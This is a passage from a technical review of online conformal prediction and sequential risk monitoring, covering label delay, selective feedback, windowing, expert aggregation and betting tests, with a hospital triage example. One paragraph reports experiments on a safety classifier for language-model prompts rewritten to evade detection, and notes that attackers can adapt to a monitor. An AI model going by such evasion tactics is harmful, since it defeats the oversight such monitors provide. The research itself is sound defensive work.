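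The labels that arrive promptly aren't enough to detect such a change. Forty confirmed misses could come from 80 misses with half of them confirmed, or from 100 misses with 40% confirmed. Tu and Giesecke prove more generally that, without assumptions about how labels become available, the data don't determine coverage in rounds without labels. For their own long-run guarantee, they assume that labels go missing completely at random.

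Arrival times can help estimate the eventual number of misses if the shape of the delay distribution is known. Suppose the hospital confirms 40 misses within 10 rounds of the visit and another 24 in the next 10. If the delay is exponential, each further 10 rounds would bring 60% as many as the previous 10, for an eventual total of 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. This works even if the laboratory has just slowed down, but it fails if some misses are never discovered, because they would leave these counts unchanged.

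A random audit doesn't need that assumption. If the hospital pays for rapid confirmation of a random 2% of patients, it gets about 140 unbiased labels over the stream. At a 10% miss rate, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the audit is precise enough to detect a true miss rate of 20% but not to tell 12.5% from 10%.

### When a decision determines who gets a label

A system's decisions can determine which labels it receives, as when a hospital follows up only the patients it admits. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) studies this problem for systems that choose one of several actions in each round and see only the outcome of that action. The goal is to construct prediction sets for the outcome of a particular action that have the intended miss rate over all rounds, including those in which the system chose a different action.

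The method replaces the observed loss in adaptive conformal inference with a weighted loss, which is L(t)/π(t) if the system chose the action in question and 0 otherwise. Here π(t) is the probability of that choice given the input and the history. Suppose the hospital admits 80% of patients with chest pain and 20% of patients with a cough. Among admitted patients, a miss then counts 1.25 times for a patient with chest pain and 5 times for a patient with a cough.

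In a simulation with 20,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the unweighted method kept the average miss rate in the logged data within about a thousandth of the target, however strongly the outcomes shifted. But its miss rate for the action over all rounds moved further from the target as the shift grew. A hospital that looked only at its admitted patients would therefore not detect the problem. The weighted method stayed close to an ideal benchmark.

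The weighting is valid only without *unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the recorded information accounts for every link between the choice and the outcome. If a doctor admits a patient for looking unwell and nobody records this, the probability in the weight is wrong. The method also fails for the kinds of patients the hospital never admits, because their probability of admission is zero. Admitting a small random share of borderline cases would solve both problems for those cases, but it would take up beds.

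### Asking for labels

A system can also choose which labels to request. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a strict version in which the system can either issue a prediction set or request the label in each round, but not both. In the triage example, the system would send a few patients straight to a specialist without issuing a shortlist. It would issue shortlists for the others but never learn their diagnoses, so it could not find out whether any of those shortlists was right.

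The OCPQ algorithm requests the label with a fixed probability ε in each round. Otherwise, it draws a threshold m from a finite grid and lists every diagnosis whose probability is within m of the highest probability. At m = 0, the list contains only the top diagnosis, and at m = 1 it contains all of them. A threshold's reward in a round is 1 − m(1 − β) if its list contains the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, where the user chooses β. At β = 0.9, the reward for a correct list ranges from 0.9 for the full list to 1 for the top diagnosis alone. Rounds in which the algorithm requests the label give no reward.

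One label is enough to calculate the reward every threshold on the grid would have received in that round. OCPQ keeps a running total for each threshold. It adds 1 in a round without a label request and 1 − (1 − reward)/ε in a round with one, so the amount added equals the true reward on average. The probability of drawing a threshold grows exponentially with its total.

The coverage guarantee follows from a comparison with the full list, which earns β in every round.

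1. The best fixed threshold earns at least βT in total.
2. If the regret against that threshold is at most N, OCPQ earns at least βT − N.
3. No round earns more than 1, and only rounds with a correct list earn anything. At least βT − N rounds therefore have a correct list.

The regret has three sources: the rounds used for requests, the noise from dividing by ε, and the time needed to learn. More requests increase the first and reduce the second. Skalse and colleagues balance them with ε = T^(−1/3), which gives an expected regret of at most T^(2/3) × (2√(ln|M|) + 1) for a grid of |M| thresholds. They show that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly in this setting. Adaptively choosing when to make each request doesn't improve the worst case either.

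Over T = 7,000 rounds, OCPQ would request about 366 labels, or 5.2% of rounds. With 32 thresholds, expected coverage is at least β − 0.25, so setting β = 0.9 guarantees expected coverage of only about 65%. This bound counts every label request as a miss, even though a specialist sees those patients. The guarantee is too weak for a 10% target on a stream of this length.

OCPQ did much better in experiments. Skalse and colleagues used it with a classifier that sorted prompts sent to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on versions rewritten to evade detection. OCPQ's coverage stayed above the theoretical bound on both, with labels for only about 5% of prompts. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, produced modestly smaller sets at the same coverage.

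On the rewritten prompts with β = 0.75, increasing the grid from 8 thresholds to 64 cut the average set from 5.75 classes to 2.99 and coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. The guarantee also assumes that the stream is fixed in advance. Earlier shortlists don't affect which illnesses patients have, but the assumption can fail for a safety monitor, because people trying to get past it can adjust to what it lets through.

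### Seeing the label only when the list contains it

Suppose the clinician tests each patient only for the listed conditions. If one test is positive, the hospital learns the diagnosis. If all are negative, it learns only that the patient's condition is not on the list. This is called *semi-bandit feedback*.

The basic threshold update uses only the hit or miss, so missing scores don't affect it. Methods that recalibrate on past scores lose coverage, because they record a score only when it is below the threshold. If the threshold covers 90% of patients, the recorded scores are the lowest 90%, and a new threshold at the 90th percentile of those covers only 81%. Repeating the procedure on newly recorded scores lowers coverage to 73%.

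Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, also take list length into account. Like Skalse and colleagues' method, theirs chooses from a grid of thresholds, but it learns from the lists it issues. After a hit, the true score is known, so the algorithm can calculate the loss of every threshold. After a miss, every shorter list would have missed too, but longer ones might have hit. The algorithm provisionally scores the longer lists as misses, apart from a bonus that encourages it to try them. The data stream may depend on earlier lists, which OCPQ's guarantee doesn't allow.

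For a grid of K thresholds, the regret per round over T rounds shrinks in proportion to √(K ln K / T), which is faster than OCPQ's T^(−1/3). With 20 thresholds and 7,000 rounds, the main term of the bound is still 0.38 before multiplying by the range of the loss, which is about 0.7 at α = 0.1.

Their step from regret to coverage is less convincing. The bound on the excess miss rate includes a correction term that they treat as vanishing, but this term contains the excess miss rate itself. Comparing the algorithm with always returning the full list gives a clearer result. At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.19 for a hit and 0.91 for a miss, apart from a penalty for long lists that fades as T grows. The full list always has a loss of 0.19, so each miss adds 0.72 to the regret. If the regret per round goes to zero, the miss rate must also go to zero, not to 10%. The method is therefore safe in the long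 run, but its lists may become longer than necessary.

The experiments partly fit this reading. On aerofoil noise measurements whose inputs shifted a third of the way through the stream, the method missed less often than its 10% target allowed and produced larger sets than a method that received every label. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its miss rate approached the 15% target over 50,000 rounds, even when the scores changed over time. An earlier semi-bandit method, whose guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution, had difficulty adapting to the same changes.

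## Choosing how fast to forget: windows, weights and several step sizes

The hospital also has to decide how long to keep using each label. An old label may describe patients unlike those arriving today, but discarding it leaves a smaller sample. If the hospital updates the threshold after each observed error, the step size determines how quickly old labels lose influence. A hospital that stores past scores can instead recalculate the threshold every round from recent patients.

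### Windows and decaying weights

A *sliding window* applies the split conformal recipe to the w newest labelled patients. With w = 199 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 180th smallest score, and each new label replaces the oldest. *Decaying weights* keep every patient but multiply each patient's weight by ρ each round. The threshold is then the score with about 90% of the total weight at or below it. With ρ = 0.99, the labels have the same average age and sampling error as in a window of 199.

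The decaying weights respond sooner than the window to a sudden change. When the children's clinic closes, half the excess risk is gone once a fifth of the weight belongs to patients from after the closure. This takes 71 rounds with the window and 54 with the decaying weights, because they count the newest labels most. The expected extra misses are 26 with the window and 23 with the decaying weights, compared with 15 for one shared threshold with η = 0.01.

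With windows or weights, late labels can't make the threshold oscillate, because a patient's score doesn't depend on the threshold in use when that patient arrived. But the calculation doesn't account for whether past lists were right, so nothing corrects a threshold that steady drift keeps slightly too low, and there is no long-run guarantee for arbitrary data. Both schemes also forget old data as quickly in calm periods as during drift, whereas a restart discards it only after a detected change.

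### A bound that includes the drift

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal risk control to weighted samples. Each past patient i gets a weight between 0 and 1, and W is the sum of these weights. The threshold is the smallest λ that satisfies

W/(W + 1) × R(λ) + B/(W + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is now the weighted average loss. A sliding window is the special case with weights of 1 inside the window and 0 outside. The method guarantees

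expected loss of the new patient ≤ α + (B − A) × Σ q(i)·D(i).

All losses lie between A and B, and q(i) is patient i's weight divided by W + 1. D(i) is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here the two distributions are those of the whole sequence of patients before and after swapping patient i with the new patient. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every D(i) is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

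The proof resembles the one for exchangeable data.

1. Let the new patient trade places with patient i. Let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the weighted average loss of all n + 1 patients, with a weight of 1 in the last place, is at most α. No other place has a higher weight, so the earlier argument still applies and the new patient's loss at λ is no greater than at λ′.
2. The new patient now occupies place i. Without the trade, patient i would be there. The trade changes the expected loss in that place by at most (B − A)·D(i).
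3. Average over all places with the weights q. The weighted average loss is at most α by construction, which leaves α plus the weighted sum of distances.

The theorem requires a bounded, monotone loss and weights chosen without looking at the data. A version with conditional distances also allows weights based on how similar two patients are.

In one experiment, Farinhas and colleagues generated 2,000 rounds of data with ten possible labels per case. The loss was the share of a case's true labels missing from the set, and the target was 0.2. The weights decayed by a factor of 0.99 per round.

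| Data | Mean loss with equal weights | Mean loss with decaying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Change points at rounds 500 and 1,500 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

Part of the improvement comes from a safety margin, the term B/(W + 1). Calibration used only every second round, so W was about 50 and the margin was about 0.02. This is why the weighted method stayed 0.02 below the target even on independent draws. Without the margin, its mean loss with change points would probably have been slightly above 0.2.

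The hospital can't calculate the bound for its own stream, because D(i) compares distributions and the hospital sees only one patient from each. It would also need to know the distribution of today's patients, but its newest label is 31 rounds old.

Assuming a limit on how fast the distribution drifts would help bound the miss rate. For independent patients, D(i) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of patient i and the new patient. If the distribution moved by at most 0.0001 per round, a window of 200 labels with a 30-round delay would keep the expected miss rate below about 0.126. But a hospital that doesn't know the drift has no basis for choosing such a limit, and a sudden change violates it. When the clinic closes, the distance between the old and new distributions of true scores is 0.75, so the bound for a window of old labels is at least 0.85, although the actual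 miss rate is 0.4.

Farinhas and colleagues also use the bound to choose the weights. Minimising the drift term alone would give every past patient a weight of zero, so they add a reward for spreading the weights out. If the distance grows steadily with the age of the data, the resulting weights decay exponentially. This justifies the shape of the weights, but the decay rate still depends on the unknown speed of the drift and on how strongly the user rewards spreading.

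*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) concludes that no extension based on deviations from exchangeability is reliable when the shift may be large, sudden and unknown. The remaining option is the online update, which has a weaker, long-run guarantee.

### How long the window should be

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the miss rate at a fixed threshold rises by v = 0.0001 per round, or one percentage point every 100 rounds. A window of w labels gives a threshold whose miss rate has a sampling error of about √(0.1 × 0.9/w) = 0.3/√w. The labels in the window are between d + 1 and d + w rounds old, so their average age is about w/2 + d and the threshold lags behind by v(w/2 + d). The total error is

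0.3/√w + v(w/2 + d).

Setting the derivative to zero gives w^(3/2) = 0.3/v = 3,000, so the best window has about 208 labels.

| Window w | Sampling error | Drift error with d = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 0.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 208 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The delay contributes v·d = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, for every window length, because even the newest label is more than d rounds old. Since this amount doesn't depend on w, it doesn't change which window is best.

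This last result depends on adding the two errors. If the hospital minimises the mean squared error instead, an increase in the lag adds more error when the lag is already large, so the delay shortens the best window from 262 labels to 244. The difference hardly matters, because the total error changes slowly near its minimum.

A wrong guess about the drift matters more. If the hospital overestimates the drift rate by a factor of ten, it chooses a window of 45 and has a total error of 5.0 points. If it underestimates the rate by a factor of ten, it chooses a window of 965 and has a total error of 6.1 points.

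### Running several step sizes at once

The step size poses the same problem. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès avoid choosing a single step size. Their later algorithm, *dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference* (DtACI), runs several copies of the basic update, called *experts*, each with a different step size. In their experiments, they use eight experts, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. One round goes as follows.

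1. The system issues a list based on the weighted average of the experts' working levels.
2. When the label arrives, it calculates the pinball loss of each expert's level and multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−κ × loss), where κ sets how strongly losses count.
3. It takes a small share σ of all the weight and redistributes it equally.
4. Each expert updates its level according to whether its own list would have contained the true diagnosis.

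The system therefore needs the true diagnosis and its score, because a hit-or-miss report shows only whether the issued list contained that diagnosis.

Gibbs and Candès set κ and σ for stretches of 500 rounds, which gives κ = 2.76 and σ = 0.001 with α = 0.1 and eight experts. The redistribution keeps each expert's share of the weight at 1/8,000 or more, so a step size that has lost weight can regain it. When the data are stable, DtACI's expected loss over any 500 rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most about 7.3. For comparison, a correctly placed level accumulates a loss of about 22.5 over the same stretch.

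The weights respond slowly to a single change. After the clinic closes, the ideal working level falls from 0.1 to 0.025. An expert already at 0.025 then has an expected loss of 0.011 per round, compared with 0.0225 for one still at 0.1. The ratio of their weights changes by about 3% per round, so an expert that starts from the minimum share needs roughly 290 rounds to match the other's weight. Reweighting therefore works better for periods of faster or slower drift than for isolated jumps.

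In one such simulation, the mean of the data jumped back and forth by small amounts, then by amounts 20 times larger, then by small amounts again. DtACI raised and lowered its average step size accordingly. The aggregation method from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, which gives old losses about as much weight as new ones, raised its step size late and never lowered it again. When the data didn't drift, the older method did slightly better because it could settle on one step size.

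Gibbs and Candès measured DtACI's coverage in 500-day windows on four stocks. The deviations from 90% had nearly the same distribution as independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. When they grouped the days by working level, coverage was close to 90% in most groups. If DtACI had merely alternated between lists that were too long and too short, coverage would have been too high at low levels and too low at high levels.

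This method loses the exact guarantee on the number of misses, because the weighted average of the levels changes with the weights as well as with the errors, so the sum no longer telescopes. Gibbs and Candès prove exact long-run coverage only if κ and σ shrink to zero, which would stop the method from adapting. They advise against shrinking them in most situations and report that constant settings gave a small bias, with little practical effect in their examples. With the settings above, the theorem's bound on the coverage error is uninformative, because it is above 100,000 and no error can exceed 1.

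### Experts that expire

DtACI's guarantee covers stretches of one length, chosen in advance. To see why the length matters, suppose every true score is 0.2 in the first 3,500 rounds and 0.8 in the next 3,500. The best fixed threshold for all 7,000 rounds is 0.8. A system that always used it would have no regret over the whole stream, but it would give the first half of the patients unnecessarily long lists. Its regret over the first 3,500 rounds, where the best threshold is 0.2, would be 210.

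*Strongly adaptive regret* for length k is the largest regret over any k consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed threshold for those rounds:

max over all stretches of length k of [system's pinball loss − pinball loss of the best fixed threshold for that stretch].

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* presents *strongly adaptive online conformal prediction* (SAOCP), which limits this quantity for all lengths at once. As *AdaptiveConformal* explains, SAOCP's experts share one learning rate but have limited lifetimes, whereas DtACI's experts have different rates and never expire.

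A new expert starts in every round and begins at the system's previous threshold. Its lifetime in rounds is a constant g times the largest power of two that divides the round number. An expert that starts in an odd round lasts g rounds, while one that starts in round 1,056, which is 32 × 33, lasts 32g. By round 7,000, at most 12g experts are active. Each expert takes large steps at first and smaller ones as it accumulates errors. After a change, newer experts, which hold no information from the old conditions, can gain weight quickly, and longer-lived ones take over later.

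For scores between 0 and 1, the regret over any k rounds is at most 15√(k(log T + 1)). The bound grows with √k, which is nearly the best possible rate, but its constant is large. With k = T = 7,000, the bound is about 3,900. The useless system that issues nine full lists and then an empty one can have a regret of only 630 over those rounds, so the bound doesn't rule it out. That would take a stream of about 385,000 rounds.

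The experiments give better reasons to use SAOCP. They measured the worst coverage error over any 20 consecutive rounds on 4,227 daily time series, with a 90% coverage target. With forecasts from boosted decision trees, this error averaged 0.466 for ordinary split conformal prediction, 0.308 for an early version of DtACI and 0.213 for SAOCP. When the early DtACI adjusted the threshold directly instead of a working level, its error fell to 0.240. Adjusting the threshold directly therefore accounted for more of SAOCP's gain over DtACI than the expiring experts did.

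These figures partly reflect chance. Five misses in 20 rounds give an error of 0.15, and independent misses at a 10% rate would produce five or more in 4% of 20-round windows. SAOCP also covered only 86.9% of outcomes overall.

### Low regret is not the same as controlled risk

Low regret on every stretch excludes systems that reach 90% coverage with useless lists, at least in long streams, but it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage. Suppose every true score is exactly 0.5 and the threshold is always 0.4999. The pinball loss is 0.9 × 0.0001 per round, or 0.63 over 7,000 rounds, so the regret is almost zero even though every list misses the true diagnosis.

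The pinball loss depends on how far the score lies above the threshold, but every miss counts the same, however narrow. The two measures agree only if scores don't cluster near the threshold. To make this precise, Gibbs and Candès describe each patient by the highest working level at which the list still contains the true diagnosis. If these values have a density of at least p everywhere between 0 and 1, a level at distance x from the ideal one has an expected excess loss of at least px²/2. With p = 1, an average excess loss of 0.0002 means a typical distance of at most 0.02. If the miss probability also changes smoothly with the level, coverage must be close to its target.

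Scores that bunch up or leave gaps violate this condition. So does the triage example after the clinic closes, because with the old calibration sample no patient's value is above 0.25. A method therefore needs a separate proof of coverage. For SAOCP, the available proof applies to a version that picks one expert at random each round, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how smoothly the experts' weights change.

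### How delay enters the regret

Wang and Simeone review *online convex optimisation* with delayed feedback, which covers such updates for convex losses in general. Early work showed that the regret per round of gradient descent still goes to zero when the delay is fixed. Quanrud and Khashabi extended the analysis to arbitrary delays in 2015, and Wan and colleagues studied changing environments in 2024.

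A short calculation shows the effect of a fixed delay. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss, which is 0.9 here, and let s be the distance from the starting threshold to the comparison threshold, which is at most 1. With immediate feedback, the regret is at most s²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With a delay of d, the threshold takes d more steps before a label can affect it. Each step moves it by at most ηG, which adds up to ηG²d to the regret per round. In total,

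regret ≤ s²/(2η) + ηG²T(d + 1/2).

The best step size reduces this to sG√((2d + 1)T), so the limit on regret grows with the square root of the delay. For the triage stream, the limit is 75 with immediate feedback and 588 with a delay of 30. Splitting the stream into 31 interleaved copies gives a similar limit of 419.

If the comparison threshold may move, the bound also depends on its total movement P, with s² replaced by roughly s² + 2sP. If the clinic closes and reopens five times, the ideal threshold moves by 0.15 ten times, so P is 1.5 and the bound doubles to about 1,180. Drift and delay multiply each other's effect on this bound, whereas their errors added in the window example.

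The regret bound and the risk bound are also tightest at different step sizes. The step that minimises the regret bound is about 0.0017, but at that step the long-run miss rate could be up to 0.088 from its target. A larger step tightens the risk bound but loosens the regret bound. Wang and Simeone note that minimising regret doesn't directly imply long-term risk control, so they prove their risk bounds separately.

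When labels are late, a method with several experts may include some whose steps are too large to be stable. In the simplified stability model with d = 30, a working level settles only if its step is below about 0.05 in calm periods and 0.013 after the clinic closes. Two of DtACI's eight step sizes exceed the calm limit, and four exceed the limit after the closure. Reweighting should reduce the influence of oscillating experts because their losses are higher, but those losses arrive late too. In SAOCP, an expert's step is still about 0.06 after 1,000 rounds, which is above the limit of 0.026 for a threshold after the closure.

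The SAOCP experiments don't test this problem. They used a separate copy of SAOCP for each forecast horizon, up to 30 steps ahead, but all outcomes for one block of forecasts arrived before the next block began. A cautious hospital could restrict DtACI to the smaller step sizes, though DtACI would then adapt more slowly.

### Recalculating old errors

Retraining makes calibration data outdated in a different way. Suppose a model learns from each new label. After the data changes, its first forecasts are poor, and their large errors enter the calibration sample. These errors stay there after the model has improved and make the intervals too wide.

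*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) recalculates the residual of every past case in a window in each round. Each case's *leave-one-out residual* is how far off the current model would be on that case if it had learned only from the other cases in the window. The new interval uses these residuals and the corresponding leave-one-out predictions, and any of the usual updates adjusts the working level.

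Refitting the model with each case left out in turn would be slow. Jun and Ohn use kernel ridge regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes. For such models, the leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − S, where S is the weight of a case's own outcome in its own prediction. This shortcut and a fast way of adding the newest case and removing the oldest together cut the work per round from the order of n⁴ to n² for n cases, a factor of 62,500 with their window of 250 cases.

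In one simulation, the relation between ten inputs and the outcome changed abruptly after round 250 of 1,000. DtACI was run with and without recalculation, using the same regression model and a 90% coverage target. Recalculation reduced the average interval width by 30%, from 4.16 to 2.92, and coverage fell from 95.2% to 90.4%. In a second simulation, with a curved relation, it reduced the width by 19%.

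The evidence on recovery speed is less precise. Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of rounds until coverage returns to its target, but they illustrate faster recovery with curves of coverage averaged over 250 rounds, which can't show whether recovery took ten rounds or a hundred. In those curves, coverage with recalculation stayed near 90% after the change, while the other methods adapted poorly.

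The method also leaves the window length to the user. Jun and Ohn found that long windows gave wide, conservative intervals and that short ones could miss the target coverage. Their experiments used immediate labels. With a delay of 30, recalculation couldn't help during the blind period. If the hospital never retrains its triage model, recalculation changes nothing, because the old scores already come from the current model.

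## Testing whether the risk has passed its limit

Windows, weights and step sizes keep adjusting the threshold, but they don't show whether the miss rate has become unacceptable. The hospital needs to know this before it withdraws the shortlists or pays to retrain the model. It wants an alarm soon after the miss rate passes a limit, and very few alarms before that. In the examples below, the threshold stays fixed and the limit is 10% unless stated otherwise.

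### Why repeated tests give false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the hospital runs it once, on a number of labels fixed in advance. If the hospital tests every new batch of 100 labels, it runs 70 tests over the stream. With a miss rate of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^70, or 97%.

Repeating the test on all the labels so far each time a new one arrives also fails, though more slowly, because consecutive tests share most of their data. The test raises an alarm when the observed miss rate is 1.64 standard errors above 10%. Measured in standard errors, the gap between the observed and true rates keeps fluctuating, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it eventually exceeds any fixed number. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution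 shifts*, simulated this with up to 1,000 observations and a permitted error rate of 10%. The error rate of an ordinary confidence bound stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded 10% when they checked it after every observation.

The hospital could split its 5% allowance over all future tests, for example by giving the k-th test a share proportional to 1/k². The hundredth test would then have a significance level of about 0.0003%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections give much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring, because the corrections don't account for the overlap between the tests.

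### Testing by betting

The better method is to bet against the claim that the system is safe. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After the label of round t, the wealth becomes

W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + λ(t)(L(t) − ε)),

where L(t) is the loss, ε is the limit and λ(t) is the bet, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1/ε. The gambler can use all earlier losses to choose the bet, but not L(t) itself. At ε = 0.1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.9λ and a hit multiplies it by 1 − 0.1λ.

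If the probability of a miss is 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9λ) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1λ) = 1. If the probability is lower, it is at most 1. So no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average while the risk stays within its limit.

*Ville's inequality* turns this into a bound on false alarms. While the risk is within its limit, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops when the wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability p. The expected final wealth is at least 20p but can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so p is at most 0.05. This bound holds however often the hospital checks the wealth.

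An *e-process* is a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, whatever stopping rule is used. The gambler's wealth is one example. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one per round, that simultaneously contain the true value with a stated probability. The hospital can build one for a constant miss rate by running a separate wealth process against each possible rate and keeping the rates for which that wealth has never reached 1/δ.

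### How many labels an alarm needs

Suppose the true miss rate is 20%. The best fixed bet is λ = 1.11, which doubles the wealth after a miss and multiplies it by 8/9 after a hit. The average gain in log wealth per label is

0.2 × log 2 + 0.8 × log(8/9) = 0.0444.

The alarm sounds when the log wealth reaches log 20 = 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0444 = 67 labels. With a delay of 30 rounds, the 67th label arrives at the end of round 97. By then, the hospital's expected number of misses is about ten more than the limit allows.

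| True miss rate | Best fixed bet | Gain in log wealth per label | Labels until the alarm | Rounds with d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.22 | 0.0021 | 1,425 | 1,455 |
| 15% | 0.56 | 0.0122 | 245 | 275 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 0.0444 | 67 | 97 |
| 40% | 3.33 | 0.311 | 10 | 40 |

These figures are slightly too low because the last miss usually raises the wealth past 20. At a miss rate of 20%, the true average is between 67 and 83 labels.

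Halving the excess over the limit roughly quadruples the number of labels the test needs to raise an alarm, so label delay matters most when the change is large. The delay accounts for three-quarters of the time to the alarm when the children's clinic closes and the miss rate jumps to 40%, but very little of it when the rate creeps up to 12%.

The table assumes that the gambler knows the new miss rate and starts betting when it changes. A gambler who bets 1.11 in every round loses money in calm periods. At a miss rate of 10%, the log wealth falls by 0.037 per label. Making up the loss from 1,000 calm rounds would take more than 800 labels at a 20% miss rate.

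### Harmful shifts and the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the deployed model's risk with its *source risk*, the risk on data like those used to develop it. They call a shift harmful if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance the user chooses. All other shifts, including those that lower the risk, are benign. A test for any change in the distribution, by contrast, can raise an alarm over a benign shift.

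The hypothesis is that the deployment risk is at most the source risk plus the tolerance. The hospital knows neither risk, so the test uses a bound on each:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound on the source risk from a labelled sample. The bound may fail with probability δ/2.
2. After each new label, compute the lower end of a confidence sequence for the deployment risk. The probability that it ever fails is also at most δ/2.
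3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm requires at least one bound to fail, so its probability is at most δ.

The size of the source sample limits how small an increase in risk the test can detect. Suppose the lists miss 100 of 1,000 source patients and the tolerance is five percentage points. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds a margin of 4.3 points, so the alarm level is 19.3%. A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 18% would exceed the tolerance, but the test would probably never report it. Bounds that use the variance of the losses are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, which also used 1,000 source cases, the margin was about 2.5 points.

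If the deployment data drift, the test applies to the *running risk*, the average expected loss over all rounds so far. This version allows any drift but assumes that the cases are independent. It also reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the miss rate is 10% for 3,500 rounds and then rises to 20%. The running risk doesn't reach 15% until round 7,000, so a hospital with a 15% limit would get no alarm before then, even if it knew every probability exactly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk from the first round onward, so its test reacts slowly to late changes too.

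In experiments by Podkopaev and Ramdas, visible changes in the data were a poor guide to harm. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the test images. Shifting the digits within the image was arguably the mildest-looking distortion, but it was the only one that consistently triggered the alarm. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored prediction sets with a 10% target miss rate and a five-point tolerance. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

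### Testing the risk in every round

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) avoid this averaging. They test the hypothesis that the expected loss in every round, given all earlier losses, is at most ε, against the alternative that it exceeds ε in at least one round. They use the wealth update above and raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is then at most δ, even if the cases aren't independent.

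Their betting rule estimates the mean and variance of past losses and bets

(mean − ε) / (variance + (mean − ε)²),

limited to the range from 0 to 1/(2ε). The bet is zero while the estimated mean is at or below ε, which prevents the steady losses of a fixed bet. The rule is approximate. Even with the exact mean and variance for a 20% miss rate, it would bet 0.59 instead of 1.11 and need about 82 labels.

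The method can react faster by using only the most recent losses. If it uses this window only to choose the bets, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the bets still depend only on past data. If it also leaves older losses out of the wealth calculation, Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the wealth then omits the gambler's earlier losing bets.

The test can monitor many thresholds in parallel and discard each one whose wealth reaches 1/δ. When none remain, the model needs an update. The guarantee covers each threshold separately. If 100 thresholds all have a risk of exactly ε and δ is 0.05, the test could wrongly reject up to five of them on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover a hospital that keeps switching to whichever remaining threshold looks best.

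Timans and colleagues note that the parameter in rolling risk control is a running total of the same differences, L(t) − ε. Rolling risk control uses this total to change the lists, whereas the test uses the evidence to raise an alarm. A hospital that does both should test a limit above its target, because the miss probability moves around the target even in calm periods. With η = 0.01 and a 10% target, it usually moves between 8.5% and 11.5%, so the hypothesis that it never exceeds 10% would be false from the start.

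#### When detection time has a bound

If the risk exceeds ε in all but finitely many rounds, the alarm eventually comes with probability 1. The proof uses a positive lower limit on the excess, so it doesn't cover an excess that fades towards zero. A bound on the detection time needs more:

- The risk is at most ε until a single change point T.
- After T, the risk is exactly ε + μ, where μ is a constant excess.
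- The bet λ is constant and small enough to replace log(1 + x) with x.

The expected detection time is then at most about log(1/δ)/(λμ) + Tε/μ. The second term is the time needed to make up earlier losses in the worst case, where the system made no errors before the change. For T = 1,000 and ε = μ = 0.1, this term alone is 1,000 rounds.

The approximation underestimates the number of labels needed when bets are large. In the worked example, with λ = 1.11 and μ = 0.1, it gives 27 labels for the first term, whereas the exact calculation gives 67. The expected detection delay is still shorter when the rise in risk is larger, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds.

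#### Results on outliers and prediction sets

In the first experiment, a classifier trained on photographs of objects had to flag images of house numbers as outliers. The share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 rounds. The risk was the overall error rate, counting both missed outliers and ordinary images wrongly flagged. The other two experiments monitored the miss rate of prediction sets, one for land use in satellite images collected over five years and one for the condition of a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. All three experiments used ε = δ = 0.1 and 50 trials.

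The comparison method raised an alarm when the average of recent losses exceeded ε. The table gives the mean time from the true violation to the alarm.

| Task (window length) | Simple average: rounds to alarm | Simple average: thresholds with over 10% false alarms | Betting: rounds to alarm | Betting: thresholds with over 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (50) | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
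| Satellite images (365) | 137 | 3% | 239 | 0% |
| Ship turbine (50) | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |

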